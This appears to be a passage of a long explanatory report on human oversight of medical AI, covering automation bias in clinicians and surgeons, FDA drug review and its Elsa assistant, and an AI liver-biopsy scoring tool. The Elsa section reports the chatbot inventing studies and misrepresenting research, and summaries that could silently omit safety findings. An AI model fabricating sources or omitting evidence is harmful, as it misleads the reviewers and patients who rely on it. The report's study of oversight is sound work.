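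Pathologists were harder to sway in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which they estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice moved an expert from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. Correct advice fixed 29 wrong assessments. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misleads experts, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, which is worrying for surgery.

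Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors examined a mannequin and prescribed fluid and a blood-pressure drug for six imaginary patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw doses from a fictitious AI and said whether they would stop the machine from giving them automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses (92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count) and 29% of the safe ones.

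Of these experiments, this one most resembles approving a robot's next action, but its conditions made the doctors' task easier. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were not rushed, and the researchers had told them that the AI had not yet been tried on new patients. Eye-tracking showed that the doctors looked longer at the advice when it was unsafe, but did not look longer at the patient's chart or monitor. They probably noticed that the dose itself looked absurd. An instrument that appears 3 millimetres from its true position doesn't look absurd, so surgeons would probably catch far fewer errors of that kind.

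Evidence from surgeons themselves is sparse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports a study in which heart surgeons rated language models' answers on 15 difficult cases, then saw expert answers and could change their ratings. They withdrew approval in 7.6% of ratings and granted it in only 2.6%, which suggests that, despite their expertise, they had at first been too ready to accept plausible reasoning. However, grading text is very different from operating.

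A trial in the operating room would be more informative. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes one that tests AI that colours safe and unsafe areas on the video during gallbladder removal. The trial is planned to include 70 participants and finish in July 2026. Seventy operations could show whether surgeons change where they cut, but they are too few to show whether the AI prevents rare injuries to the bile duct.

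### Skill after the AI is gone

Clinicians can catch a machine's errors only if they can still do the task without it. In a Polish study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, doctors who had become used to having AI help with colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel, found fewer growths when they worked without it. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the reason. Other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload, could also lower detection rates, so the study gives serious reason to suspect that AI eroded the doctors' skill but doesn't prove it.

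The finding applies best to the visual part of surgery, because looking for a growth on a screen is similar to looking for a duct or an artery, and software can do the searching in both cases. The study provides little evidence about how well surgeons keep their manual skills. Those skills also matter because a surgeon may have to take over halfway through an operation, as the knee surgeons in Singapore sometimes did.

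*The digital scalpel* compares the problem to autopilot, which made flying much safer but weakened the manual skills and awareness of pilots who relied on it heavily. The comparison is useful but incomplete, since a surgeon has no co-pilot by default. Trainees may be at more risk than experienced surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a trainee who follows step-by-step prompts may complete an operation without learning the anatomy or how to respond when something fails. Such a trainee would never have gained the skills needed to check the machine effectively.

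### The "clinician in the loop" and its critics

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that regulators and companies have shifted responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its main example, a specialist examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision and reassure the patient, and they could be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer.

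The example shows that doctors may follow a machine even when they don't believe it, because agreeing is less trouble. Training in automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act encourages, would not help with that. Surgeons have a similar incentive to agree, because a surgeon who doubts the navigation screen has to stop, repeat the registration and keep the patient under anaesthetic for longer, usually to find that the screen was right.

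In a comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out four conditions for real oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists them: the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that hospitals should build in these conditions from the purchase of a system to its retirement, rather than rely on individuals to stay vigilant.

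A surgeon using TruDi clearly has the authority to intervene and can do so by lifting a hand. Whether there is enough time to check depends on the moment, since the screen updates ten times a second but the surgeon can usually pause. Of the four conditions, knowledge is the least well met. The Houston team observed that surgeons overestimate their own accuracy, and a surgeon can't see an artery behind bone to check whether the screen is right. All four conditions could be formally met and the surgeon could still have no independent way to detect an error. A sensible fifth condition for surgery would therefore be access to evidence that doesn't come from the machine.

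Hashimoto and colleagues add that surgeons may also use AI selectively, accepting its output only when it supports their first impression. Neither can then correct the other's mistakes, even though the system's designers were counting on the surgeon's oversight.

Defenders of human oversight can point to the intensive care experiment, which Festor and colleagues regard as evidence that oversight is important. Without the doctors, every unsafe dose would have reached the patient. Clinicians also benefit from good advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those averages, the advice would improve overall accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 divided by the sum of 4.8 and 13.4). For students, who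 gained 13.0 points from correct advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, the threshold would be about 42%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't in surgery.

Newer trials give the defenders less support. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial from 2026 in which doctors diagnosed better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether that opinion came before or after their own. But the doctors and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. It is therefore becoming harder to assume that a doctor's check makes a diagnosis more accurate. Surgery is different for now, because no AI can complete an operation on a patient alone, and someone has to deal with the failures. The BMJ article is right that a doctor's approval can't make up for a poorly tested product, but that is a reason to test products better and improve the checks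 rather than abandon them.

### When a check does more good than harm

A check can itself do harm, because people stop some correct actions and every check takes time. It helps when:

error rate × share of errors caught × harm avoided > rate of correct actions × share wrongly stopped × cost of stopping + cost of delay

Suppose a surgeon must approve before a robot clips and cuts a duct. Suppose also that wrongly stopping a correct action does 1 unit of harm, perhaps a few minutes of extra anaesthetic while the team looks again, that cutting the wrong duct does 100 units, and that each pause for approval does 0.1 units. If the robot is wrong 1% of the time and the surgeon performs like the intensive care doctors, the check prevents 0.01 × 0.83 × 100 = 0.83 units of harm per operation and causes 0.99 × 0.29 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.39 units, so it helps.

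Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The catch and stop rates in the table come from Festor and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

| Situation | Robot's error rate | Errors caught | Correct actions stopped | Cost of delay | Benefit | Total cost | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert surgeon | 1% | 83% | 29% | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.39 | Helps |
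| Alert surgeon, better robot | 0.1% | 83% | 29% | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.39 | Hurts |
| Surgeon who almost always agrees | 1% | 10% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Hurts |
| Alert surgeon, patient bleeding heavily | 1% | 83% | 29% | 2 | 0.83 | 2.29 | Hurts |

The severity of the error matters just as much. If a mistake did only 5 units of harm, like a bad skin stitch that the surgeon can redo, the benefit in the first row would fall to 0.04 and the check would do more harm than good.

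Checking by an alert surgeon stops being worthwhile once the robot's error rate falls below about 0.47%, or roughly one operation in 210. A manufacturer might use this argument to drop the approval step, but it would first have to show that its robot's error rate is that low. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 640 correct operations in a row, and SRT-H, the robot that clipped ducts on pig gallbladders, has done eight.

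The formula also shows that the surgeon's check loses value as the robot improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and the surgeon probably becomes worse at catching them. Yet a surgeon who almost always agrees with the robot may look efficient to a hospital that measures only delays and stopped operations. The hospital would also have to measure missed errors, which requires knowing when the robot was wrong.

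### Checks that could work in an operating room

A forced pause gives the surgeon time to think. The doctors in the intensive care experiment had that time, but a surgeon watching a moving tool may not. The pause works best if the surgeon uses it to form a judgement before seeing the machine's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often the clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and how often the reverse happened. In a gallbladder operation, the surgeon could name the duct aloud before the software displayed its label. With TruDi, the surgeon could touch a bony landmark and judge its position from the camera before looking at the navigation screen. A surgeon who had to do this before every movement would soon do it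 without thinking.

A second reader is a person, or sometimes an AI, who checks someone else's judgement. Requests for senior help raised the share of unsafe doses stopped or referred from 83% to 92%, although this assumes that the senior doctor would have rejected them. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, found that AI helped emergency specialists greatly in subtle cases. It also warns that junior doctors, who can gain most from a correct alert, may be the most easily misled by a wrong one.

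Adding a second human checker doesn't always help. Suppose two surgeons each catch 83% of the robot's errors and stop 29% of its correct actions, independently of each other. If either can stop the robot, they catch 97% of its errors but also stop 50% of its correct actions. If both must agree to stop it, they catch 69% of its errors and stop only 8% of its correct actions. With the values from the first row of the table and no extra delay, the net benefit is 0.44 units for one surgeon, 0.38 if either of two can stop the robot and 0.51 if both must agree. If an error caused 300 units of harm instead of 100, letting either surgeon stop the robot would be best. Hospitals should therefore let either person stop the most dangerous actions and require both to agree before stopping less dangerous ones.

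This calculation fails if both surgeons rely on the same faulty information. Two people looking at a TruDi screen with a bad registration will both see the instrument in the wrong place. The second reader should examine the original scan or repeat the landmark check. Hospitals could also have their most skilled person do the registration, which would prevent some errors that are hard to catch later. The person who prepares a machine's input can greatly affect its results. In an ultrasound experiment in the thyroid review, twenty operators scanned the same five patients with the same AI, and its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

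Surgeons also need regular practice without the machine. The cardiac surgery paper sensibly proposes testing whether trainees still perform well with the guidance off. Experienced surgeons could take the same test at intervals, in simulation or in low-risk parts of an operation. The drills should include planted errors, such as a navigation display that is off by 3 millimetres or a label on the wrong duct. If most surgeons in a hospital miss them, the hospital should not count their approval as a safeguard until it has changed the training or the display.

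## How the FDA approves a drug and where its AI assistant enters

The FDA official who signs a drug approval can't read the whole application, which may run to more than 100,000 pages. The official also can't resolve doubts by looking at a patient, as a surgeon using a navigation screen can. The official relies instead on a team of reviewers, many of whom now use AI tools such as Elsa, the agency's own assistant.

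### From application to signature

A company that has finished testing a new pill for heart failure sends the FDA the trial reports, the data on each patient, the animal studies, a description of the manufacturing process and a draft label. Staff normally have 60 days to check that nothing essential is missing. Once they accept the application, the agency aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug treats a serious condition and may improve on existing treatments. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026), by the former FDA official Grail Sipes, the agency commits to these targets under a law that makes companies pay fees for reviews. The fees provide more than half of the drug review budget.

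Reviewers from several disciplines divide the work. Physicians weigh the benefits against the side effects, pharmacologists study the dose, and chemists examine how the company makes the pill. Statisticians can rerun the company's analyses because they have the data on each patient. Inspectors may visit the factory and some of the hospitals that ran the trials.

For a difficult application, the FDA may also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the reviewers in public and usually vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote. Finally, an official signs a letter that either approves the drug or tells the company what is wrong with the application. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that official is normally the director of an office that covers a group of diseases. A division director within the office can usually approve a new version of an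 older drug.

### What the law requires of a person

Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the Secretary of Health and Human Services the power to decide whether to approve a drug. The Secretary must refuse a drug if, for example, the company has not tested its safety adequately or there is no "substantial evidence" that it works. The Secretary delegates this power to the FDA commissioner, who delegates it to officials further down. The office director who signs the letter is therefore using the Secretary's authority.

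FDA regulations require staff to keep a file on each significant decision. The file must include the recommendations of the individual employees who handled the matter, and it must show serious differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Employees may add a memo with their own views. Under section 505, a finished scientific review counts as the reviewer's work, and managers may not alter it. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish a summary review that notes disagreements within the team. The agency must also name the employees who took part in the decision, if they consent.

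Section 505 does not expressly forbid an automated decision. Sipes notes that the statute gives little detail on how approval should work and that courts have mostly let the FDA design its own process. Still, the law fits a human decision much better. Congress defined substantial evidence by what qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude from well-controlled studies. Authority is delegated to officials, and software is not one. The agency must also be able to defend its reasons in court.

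The FDA might try to get around this by adopting a rule that treats a program's output as the Secretary's own finding. In 1983 the US Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration use a fixed table to settle whether suitable jobs existed for people who claimed disability benefits. But officials still had to assess each person, and the question the table settled was much simpler than whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The precedent might support automating a check that a form is complete, but it would only weakly support automating an approval.

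In the same statute, Congress allowed human trials of a new drug to begin without an official's agreement. A company may generally start a trial 30 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency objects, even if nobody there has opened the file. But if the FDA misses its deadline for deciding whether to approve a drug, the drug stays off the market until an official acts.

### Aducanumab: a human decision that divided the reviewers

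A human signature does not guarantee that a decision was careful or that the reviewers agreed with it. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease, under a separate but similar law that covers antibodies. Biogen had stopped both of its large trials early because an interim analysis predicted failure. When it analysed more of the data, one trial showed a small benefit at the high dose and the other showed none.

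In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency's statisticians also found the evidence too weak, while its neurology reviewers were more favourable. Senior officials then approved the drug because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, which they judged reasonably likely to help patients. They had not asked the committee whether removing amyloid was likely to help, and three of its members resigned.

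The officials' reasoning later gained some support, when two other antibodies that remove amyloid slowed the disease modestly. But that doesn't show that aducanumab worked, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. A congressional investigation criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the company.

A rule that a human must decide would have changed nothing here, because humans made every decision. The duty to record dissent was more useful, because it lets anyone read the statisticians' objections and the officials' replies and judge who had the better argument. That record exists because the statisticians analysed the data themselves. If reviewers in every discipline had started from the same AI summary, they might have disagreed less, even if the evidence was just as weak.

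### Who signs under the fast vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot programme in which it promised some companies a decision in one to two months. Drugs could qualify for medical reasons, such as an unmet need, or for political ones, such as a lower price or production in the United States.

The programme also made it less clear who signs approvals. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) draws on anonymous interviews with seven current or recently departed staff members. People with direct knowledge of the matter said that the head of the drug centre, George Tidmarsh, had declined to sign voucher approvals because he doubted that the programme was legal. Sara Brenner, then the FDA's second-in-command, was next in line and also declined after looking into the legal implications. The deputy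 chief medical officer, Mallika Mundkur, took on the task. Senior leaders reportedly voted on each drug, while the staff reviewers had no vote.

According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, however, review teams make independent recommendations and discuss them with a council of senior officials, but the centre responsible for the product makes the decision through its usual process. A spokesman told Perrone that the programme prioritised "gold standard scientific review". Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under President George W. Bush, thought the law gave the commissioner broad discretion to reorganise reviews.

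The two accounts could both be partly true, since an official at the centre could sign a letter after senior leaders had in effect settled the matter. An outsider can check who signed the letter but not how freely that person decided.

The council had little time to study the evidence. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that opposes the programme, quoted the FDA's internal manual in its comment to the agency, CSPI (2026). Under the manual, reviewers had to send background material only three to five days before the council met, and the council met one to two weeks before the target date for a decision. The commissioner chaired the council but did not vote on whether a drug was approvable. This limited the commissioner's power, though perhaps only slightly, since many of the voting members reported to the commissioner.

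For the first seven approvals, CSPI counted an average of 102 days between the announcement of the voucher and the approval, with a range of 3 to 189 days. The FDA must have nearly finished its review of the three-day drug when it announced the voucher, so these numbers don't show how long reviewers had with the data. CSPI also cites a study in which drugs from older fast-track programmes needed 38% more safety changes to their labels after approval than other drugs. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of drugs that qualified, but it is a reason for caution about an even faster route.

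Peter Stein, who headed the Office of New Drugs during its contested approval of aducanumab, called the CNPV program's one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*).

By November 2026 the programme had stalled. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency had shelved it, which the health department disputed. The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs. The council had not vetted the two most recent approvals, and career scientists were again overseeing the timelines for the remaining drugs. The episode had little to do with AI, but a reviewer with one month instead of ten has a much stronger reason to rely on a summary from Elsa.

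### Elsa's first months

Elsa is a chatbot built on a large language model, and FDA staff use it to search, summarise and draft documents. It developed from CDER GPT, an earlier program in the agency's drug centre. Commissioner Marty Makary announced Elsa on 2 June 2025, almost a month ahead of schedule. He quoted a reviewer who said that a task that had taken two to three days now took six minutes.

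Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that the model's knowledge stopped at April 2024, and that it named a former commissioner when someone asked who ran the agency. Another reviewer was happier with the tool after uploading test reports, asking questions about them, and finding only two minor mistakes when checking the answers.

In July 2025 CNN reported a more serious problem. Three current or former employees said that Elsa invented studies and misrepresented real research, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Others found it useful for meeting notes and summaries. Makary conceded that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate", or make things up, and said other language models did the same. An FDA spokesman accused CNN of relying on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current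 version, but he didn't answer when Gizmodo asked what was inaccurate.

The FDA's main technical response to hallucination was to make Elsa cite its sources. Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer, first said that Elsa could not hallucinate when staff used it on documents. He then narrowed the claim in RAPS's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate*, saying it was true only if Elsa searched a document library and had to cite it. Otherwise, he said, Elsa could hallucinate like any other model.

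Even the narrower claim is too strong. Requiring the model to cite its sources makes it much harder for it to invent a study, because the reviewer can open the cited document, but the model can still misread that document. For example, a summary might cite the correct page for 14 cases of liver injury but describe them as mild when two of the patients needed a transplant.

### From chatbot to agents and a shared database

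On 1 December 2025 the FDA gave all its employees access to AI agents. The agency listed reviews of new products and "review validation" among the possible uses and stressed that staff could choose whether to use the agents. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI*, the agency told the news site STAT that the rollout was exploratory and that agents would not make regulatory decisions or replace human judgement.

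Review validation could mean several things, including an agent checking a human reviewer's arithmetic or a person validating a review that an agent drafted. In the second case, the agent forms the first opinion, and the person may never form an independent one.

Elsa 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026, together with a data platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). The FDA said HALO combined more than 40 separate systems for applications and submissions. Staff had previously uploaded documents to Elsa for each chat. Joining the two systems let them search the agency's data from within Elsa, officials explained in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026). The new version could also draw charts, analyse numbers, read scanned pages and run agents built by staff. By then the agency had moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's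 Gemini.

*US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new implant. The reviewer would once have searched separate systems for earlier submissions, related devices, trial results and injury reports, but can now search all of them with one question. This benefits safety as well as speed, because old scanned files also become searchable and the reviewer may find a forgotten warning.

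The change also gives Elsa more influence over what reviewers see. Reviewers know about the documents they upload themselves, but if Elsa searches 40 systems and returns six documents, they may not know that a seventh exists. The table shows where this could matter for the heart failure pill. The FDA has used Elsa to summarise side effects, compare labels and pick inspection targets. The other uses in the table, and all the mistakes, are illustrations.

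| Stage | What a person decides | What the AI could do | A mistake that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Whether the application is complete | Look for missing documents | It takes a trial plan for the missing trial report |
| Scientific review | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | Summarise side effects, draw charts, find earlier submissions | It leaves out a pattern of liver injury |
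| Inspection | Which factories and trial sites to visit | Rank them by risk | It puts a careless trial site at the bottom |
| Labelling | What doctors and patients need to know | Compare the draft with labels of similar drugs | It overlooks a missing warning |
| Signature | Whether to approve | Condense the reviews for the official | It smooths over a statistician's objection |

The last mistake would be the hardest for the signing official to notice, but the official can easily prevent it by asking each discipline's reviewers directly whether they agree.

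### How many staff use it

Officials have given several figures for the use of AI at the FDA, and they measure different things.

| When | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 6,000 employees used Elsa each week | Walsh, at an industry meeting |
| December 2025 | More than 70% of staff had used Elsa voluntarily | The FDA, from internal data |
| April 2026 | More than 90% of reviewers were using AI tools | Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to a House committee |

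The 70% figure covers all staff and one tool, while the 90% figure covers only reviewers and any AI tool, so together they don't show steady growth. An employee who once used Elsa to tidy up an email could count towards either figure.

The figures also don't show what people used Elsa for. Kennedy said reviewers were using AI to speed up drug approvals. But Makary, who had often made large claims too, told CNN in 2025 that most staff used Elsa for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official for AI policy who now works for Parexel, a company that runs drug trials, doesn't believe staff use it for final decisions. To judge Elsa's influence on approvals, an outsider would need to know how often reviewers used it to assess safety or effectiveness,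 and how often they corrected it.

### Rules, promises and what outsiders can check

The FDA has described many safeguards for its AI. Some have the force of law, some are instructions to staff and others are only statements to the press.

| Safeguard | What it rests on | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| An official approves or refuses each drug | Statute and written delegations | The signature on the approval letter |
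| Staff record their disagreements | Statute and regulation | The published reviews, for many new drugs |
| Elsa is not a "decision maker", and humans must make all regulatory decisions | A disclaimer inside the tool | Very little |
| Users verify Elsa's answers | The disclaimer, training and pop-up messages | Very little |
| Experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" | An FDA announcement | Nothing, unless the agency publishes records |
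| Agents make no regulatory decisions | A statement to a news site | Only that a person signed |
| The models do not train on companies' data | FDA announcements | Nothing directly |

The promise that experts verify all inputs is the most ambitious, and it is hard to believe if taken literally. Checking every document that Elsa used from 40 systems would take up much of the time saved. Staff more likely check the answers that look important or odd. That may be sensible, but it is a different safeguard and works poorly against errors that look ordinary.

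At a conference in May 2026, FDA officials called their approach "human in the lead" and said that AI was not making regulatory decisions, but they would not rule out letting it do so in the future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Section 505 does not expressly ban this, so the current limit depends partly on the agency's own policy, which a later commissioner could try to change.

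A federal memo could make some of these promises mandatory. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health and safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an assessment of the likely impact, continued monitoring, training and human oversight.

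Drug approvals affect health, so whether Elsa counts as high-impact depends on whether its output is a "principal basis" for the decision. The FDA could argue that it never is, because the output passes through a review team and an official before any decision is made. That argument is right for meeting notes but much less convincing for a summary of side effects that nobody compares with the original reports. Agencies list their AI systems in public inventories, but a single entry for a general-purpose assistant can't show this difference. The FDA would do better to classify each use separately and treat summaries of safety and effectiveness data as high-impact.

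The number of AI uses that the FDA reported in the inventories rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a count by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, cited in BioPharma Dive. The increase could reflect better reporting as well as more use of AI.

### What a summary can hide

Citations help reviewers check what is in a summary, but they don't reveal what was left out. As Gizmodo notes, only someone who reads the original can be sure that nothing important is missing.

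Spot checks can easily miss what a summary omits. Suppose the heart failure application includes 300 written accounts of serious side effects, and Elsa's summary leaves out three that together suggest liver damage. A reviewer who reads 30 of the accounts at random has about a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three. Reading 150 raises the chance to about 88%, but requires half the reading that the summary was supposed to save. A reviewer who finds only one of the three might still not recognize the pattern.

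The patient data give the FDA a better defence. A statistician who analyses the blood tests of everyone in the trial may see that liver enzymes rose in the treated group, even if the summary left this out. A sinus surgeon with a faulty navigation screen may lack such independent evidence. This check protects patients only if the statistician works from the data rather than from Elsa's description of them.

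Walsh's other defence was that work at the FDA passes through many people, so there is "not really a chance" that something goes out without a lot of eyes on it. Several layers of review catch more errors than one if each layer examines the evidence separately. But if a reviewer, a team leader and an office director all read the same summary, they all miss what it leaves out. Athni warns that HALO could make this worse, since an error in finding or combining data may spread through the whole review instead of staying in one chat.

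Companies will also adapt their applications to Elsa. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises them to make the main parts of an application "AI-ready", with consistent terms and conclusions that a reviewer can easily trace to the tables. This would also help human reviewers. But a company that knows how Elsa selects information could put good results where Elsa will pick them up and describe bad ones in words it tends to skip. The FDA could test for this by running Elsa on applications with known problems in hard-to-find places.

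Reviewers might also lose skill. They learn to recognize an unusual account of side effects by reading hundreds of accounts, so a new reviewer who has mostly read summaries may not learn to do this. Athni raises this as a risk but does not present evidence that it has happened at the FDA. The experiments on clinicians and automation bias make it plausible, though a drug reviewer has weeks to reconsider and colleagues who may disagree.

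### Fewer people to check

The FDA introduced Elsa while it was losing staff. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month. According to Perrone, the drug centre lost 20% of its staff to retirements, buyouts and resignations in the year to January 2026. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026.

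The FDA missed several target dates for drug decisions in 2025. Fierce Biotech's *FDA adopts agentic artificial intelligence in latest push* describes a letter in which hundreds of industry leaders said they were worried about the agency's ability to function. They cited a survey in which 82% of respondents had concerns such as layoffs, missed deadlines and leadership turnover at the agency.

These shortages make AI both more useful and more dangerous. If Elsa saves a reviewer two days of searching for old submissions, the reviewer can spend those days on the trial data. But a manager may instead assign the reviewer another application. The FDA would then process as many drugs as before with fewer people, and reviewers would probably cut back first on checking, because nobody outside the agency would see it.

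One employee told CNN that anything you don't have time to double-check is unreliable. This suggests that the agency should subtract the time needed to verify Elsa's output from the time Elsa saves. Makary's reviewer, who cut a task from days to six minutes, may have been doing something that needed little checking, such as comparing two documents. If the reviewer was assessing a trial, six minutes was not enough to do the work and check it.

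### New leaders, old promises

Most of the people who made these promises have left. Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, six days after Elsa 4.0 launched. Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, also left. Fakhouri told BioPharma Dive that it was now unclear who led or governed AI across the agency. She thought each division might go back to running its own projects and efforts to be more open about AI could slow.

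Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner, said that AI remained a top priority. He also confirmed that Makary's informal statements did not represent official policy, and Fakhouri expected new policies to go through the regular process again. This is mostly good, since companies and patients need rules they can rely on. But many of Elsa's safeguards exist only as announcements and remarks, and unless the FDA puts them in a binding internal policy, staff and outsiders can't be sure which ones still hold.

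Diamantas's resignation as acting commissioner took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). His successor is Sara Brenner, who had reportedly declined the job of signing voucher approvals. In November the White House had withdrawn its nominee for permanent commissioner, Heidi Overton, after support among Senate Republicans wavered (Associated Press, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Some analysts think the agency will now have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026). A new deputy commissioner for drugs, Jeff Vacirca, is due to start early in 2027 (Inquisitr, *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

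According to the reports about the vouchers, Tidmarsh refused to sign the approvals and Brenner turned down the authority to sign them, both over legal concerns. If so, they showed what requiring a human signature can add, because software that ranked or summarised applications would not have produced a refusal like theirs. Yet the approvals went ahead once another official agreed to sign, so one person's refusal delays a decision only if the agency can't have someone else sign.

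The FDA could make Elsa's role much easier to check without slowing reviews. Each published review could include a line stating whether the reviewer used AI, for which task, and how they verified the result. The agency could also publish how often Elsa leaves out important facts when staff test it on old applications with known problems. Fakhouri wants the agency to tell companies how its reviewers use AI, partly so that companies can prepare better applications, and patients have at least as good a claim to know. Congress could require such disclosure when it renews the law on review fees, which Sipes expects by the end of September 2027.

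## An AI reader of liver biopsies in drug trials: how regulators admit AI-made evidence

FDA statisticians who distrust a summary from Elsa can check it against the data on each patient, but that helps less when an AI produced some of the data. In trials of drugs for a common liver disease, companies may now use an AI tool called AIM-NASH to score the biopsies used to decide who enters a trial and whether the drug worked. Its scores can therefore influence an approval before any official reads the application.

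The disease is metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. It can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer and death. Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025) cites an estimate that 1.5% to 6.5% of US adults have MASH. Doctors used to call the disease NASH, which explains the tool's earlier name. PathAI, the Boston company that makes the tool, now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist.

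### Why one biopsy gets several scores

A trial might need many years to show that a MASH drug prevents liver failure. The FDA therefore accepts some improvements seen in biopsies as reasonably likely to predict a benefit, which is enough for accelerated approval. The agency used the same kind of reasoning to approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

A pathologist scores a biopsy by examining stained slices of liver. Fat and inflammation each get 0 to 3 points, and ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells, gets 0 to 2. Scarring has its own scale, from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (cirrhosis). Many trials admit only patients with at least 4 points in total, at least 1 for each feature, and scarring at stage 2 or 3. A drug can succeed by clearing the disease without worsening the scars, or by reducing scarring by one stage without worsening the disease.

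Pathologists often disagree about these scores. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, reviewed PathAI's studies of the problem in its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). In one study, pairs of pathologists gave the same biopsy the same score 70% of the time for fat, 62% for scarring, 56% for ballooning and 45% for inflammation. Training has not solved this, and pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings.

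Random errors in reading biopsies can hide a drug's benefit. Suppose scarring really improves in 40% of treated patients and 20% of those on placebo, but pathologists misjudge one in five of the patients who improved and one in five of those who didn't. The trial would then record improvement in 44% of treated patients and 32% of those on placebo, shrinking the difference from 20 percentage points to 12. The company would need about three times as many patients to detect the benefit. Many trials therefore have two experts read each biopsy and a third settle disagreements, which is slow and expensive.

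### How the tool scores

A laboratory scans the slides and uploads the images. Neural networks then label every pixel as fat, inflammation, ballooning, scar tissue or something else. These networks learned from 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, according to EMA (Reuters gives 59). A different kind of network converts the resulting map into scores. It learned from scores that ten liver pathologists had given to whole slides.

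Because those ten pathologists disagreed, PathAI had the scoring network estimate each one's bias during training. If one tended to score ballooning high, the network learned a correction for that person. When the tool scores a new biopsy, it leaves out these biases and gives only the common estimate. This is a sensible way to remove individual biases, but it can't remove a mistake that all ten made, because the network can't distinguish a shared mistake from a correct score.

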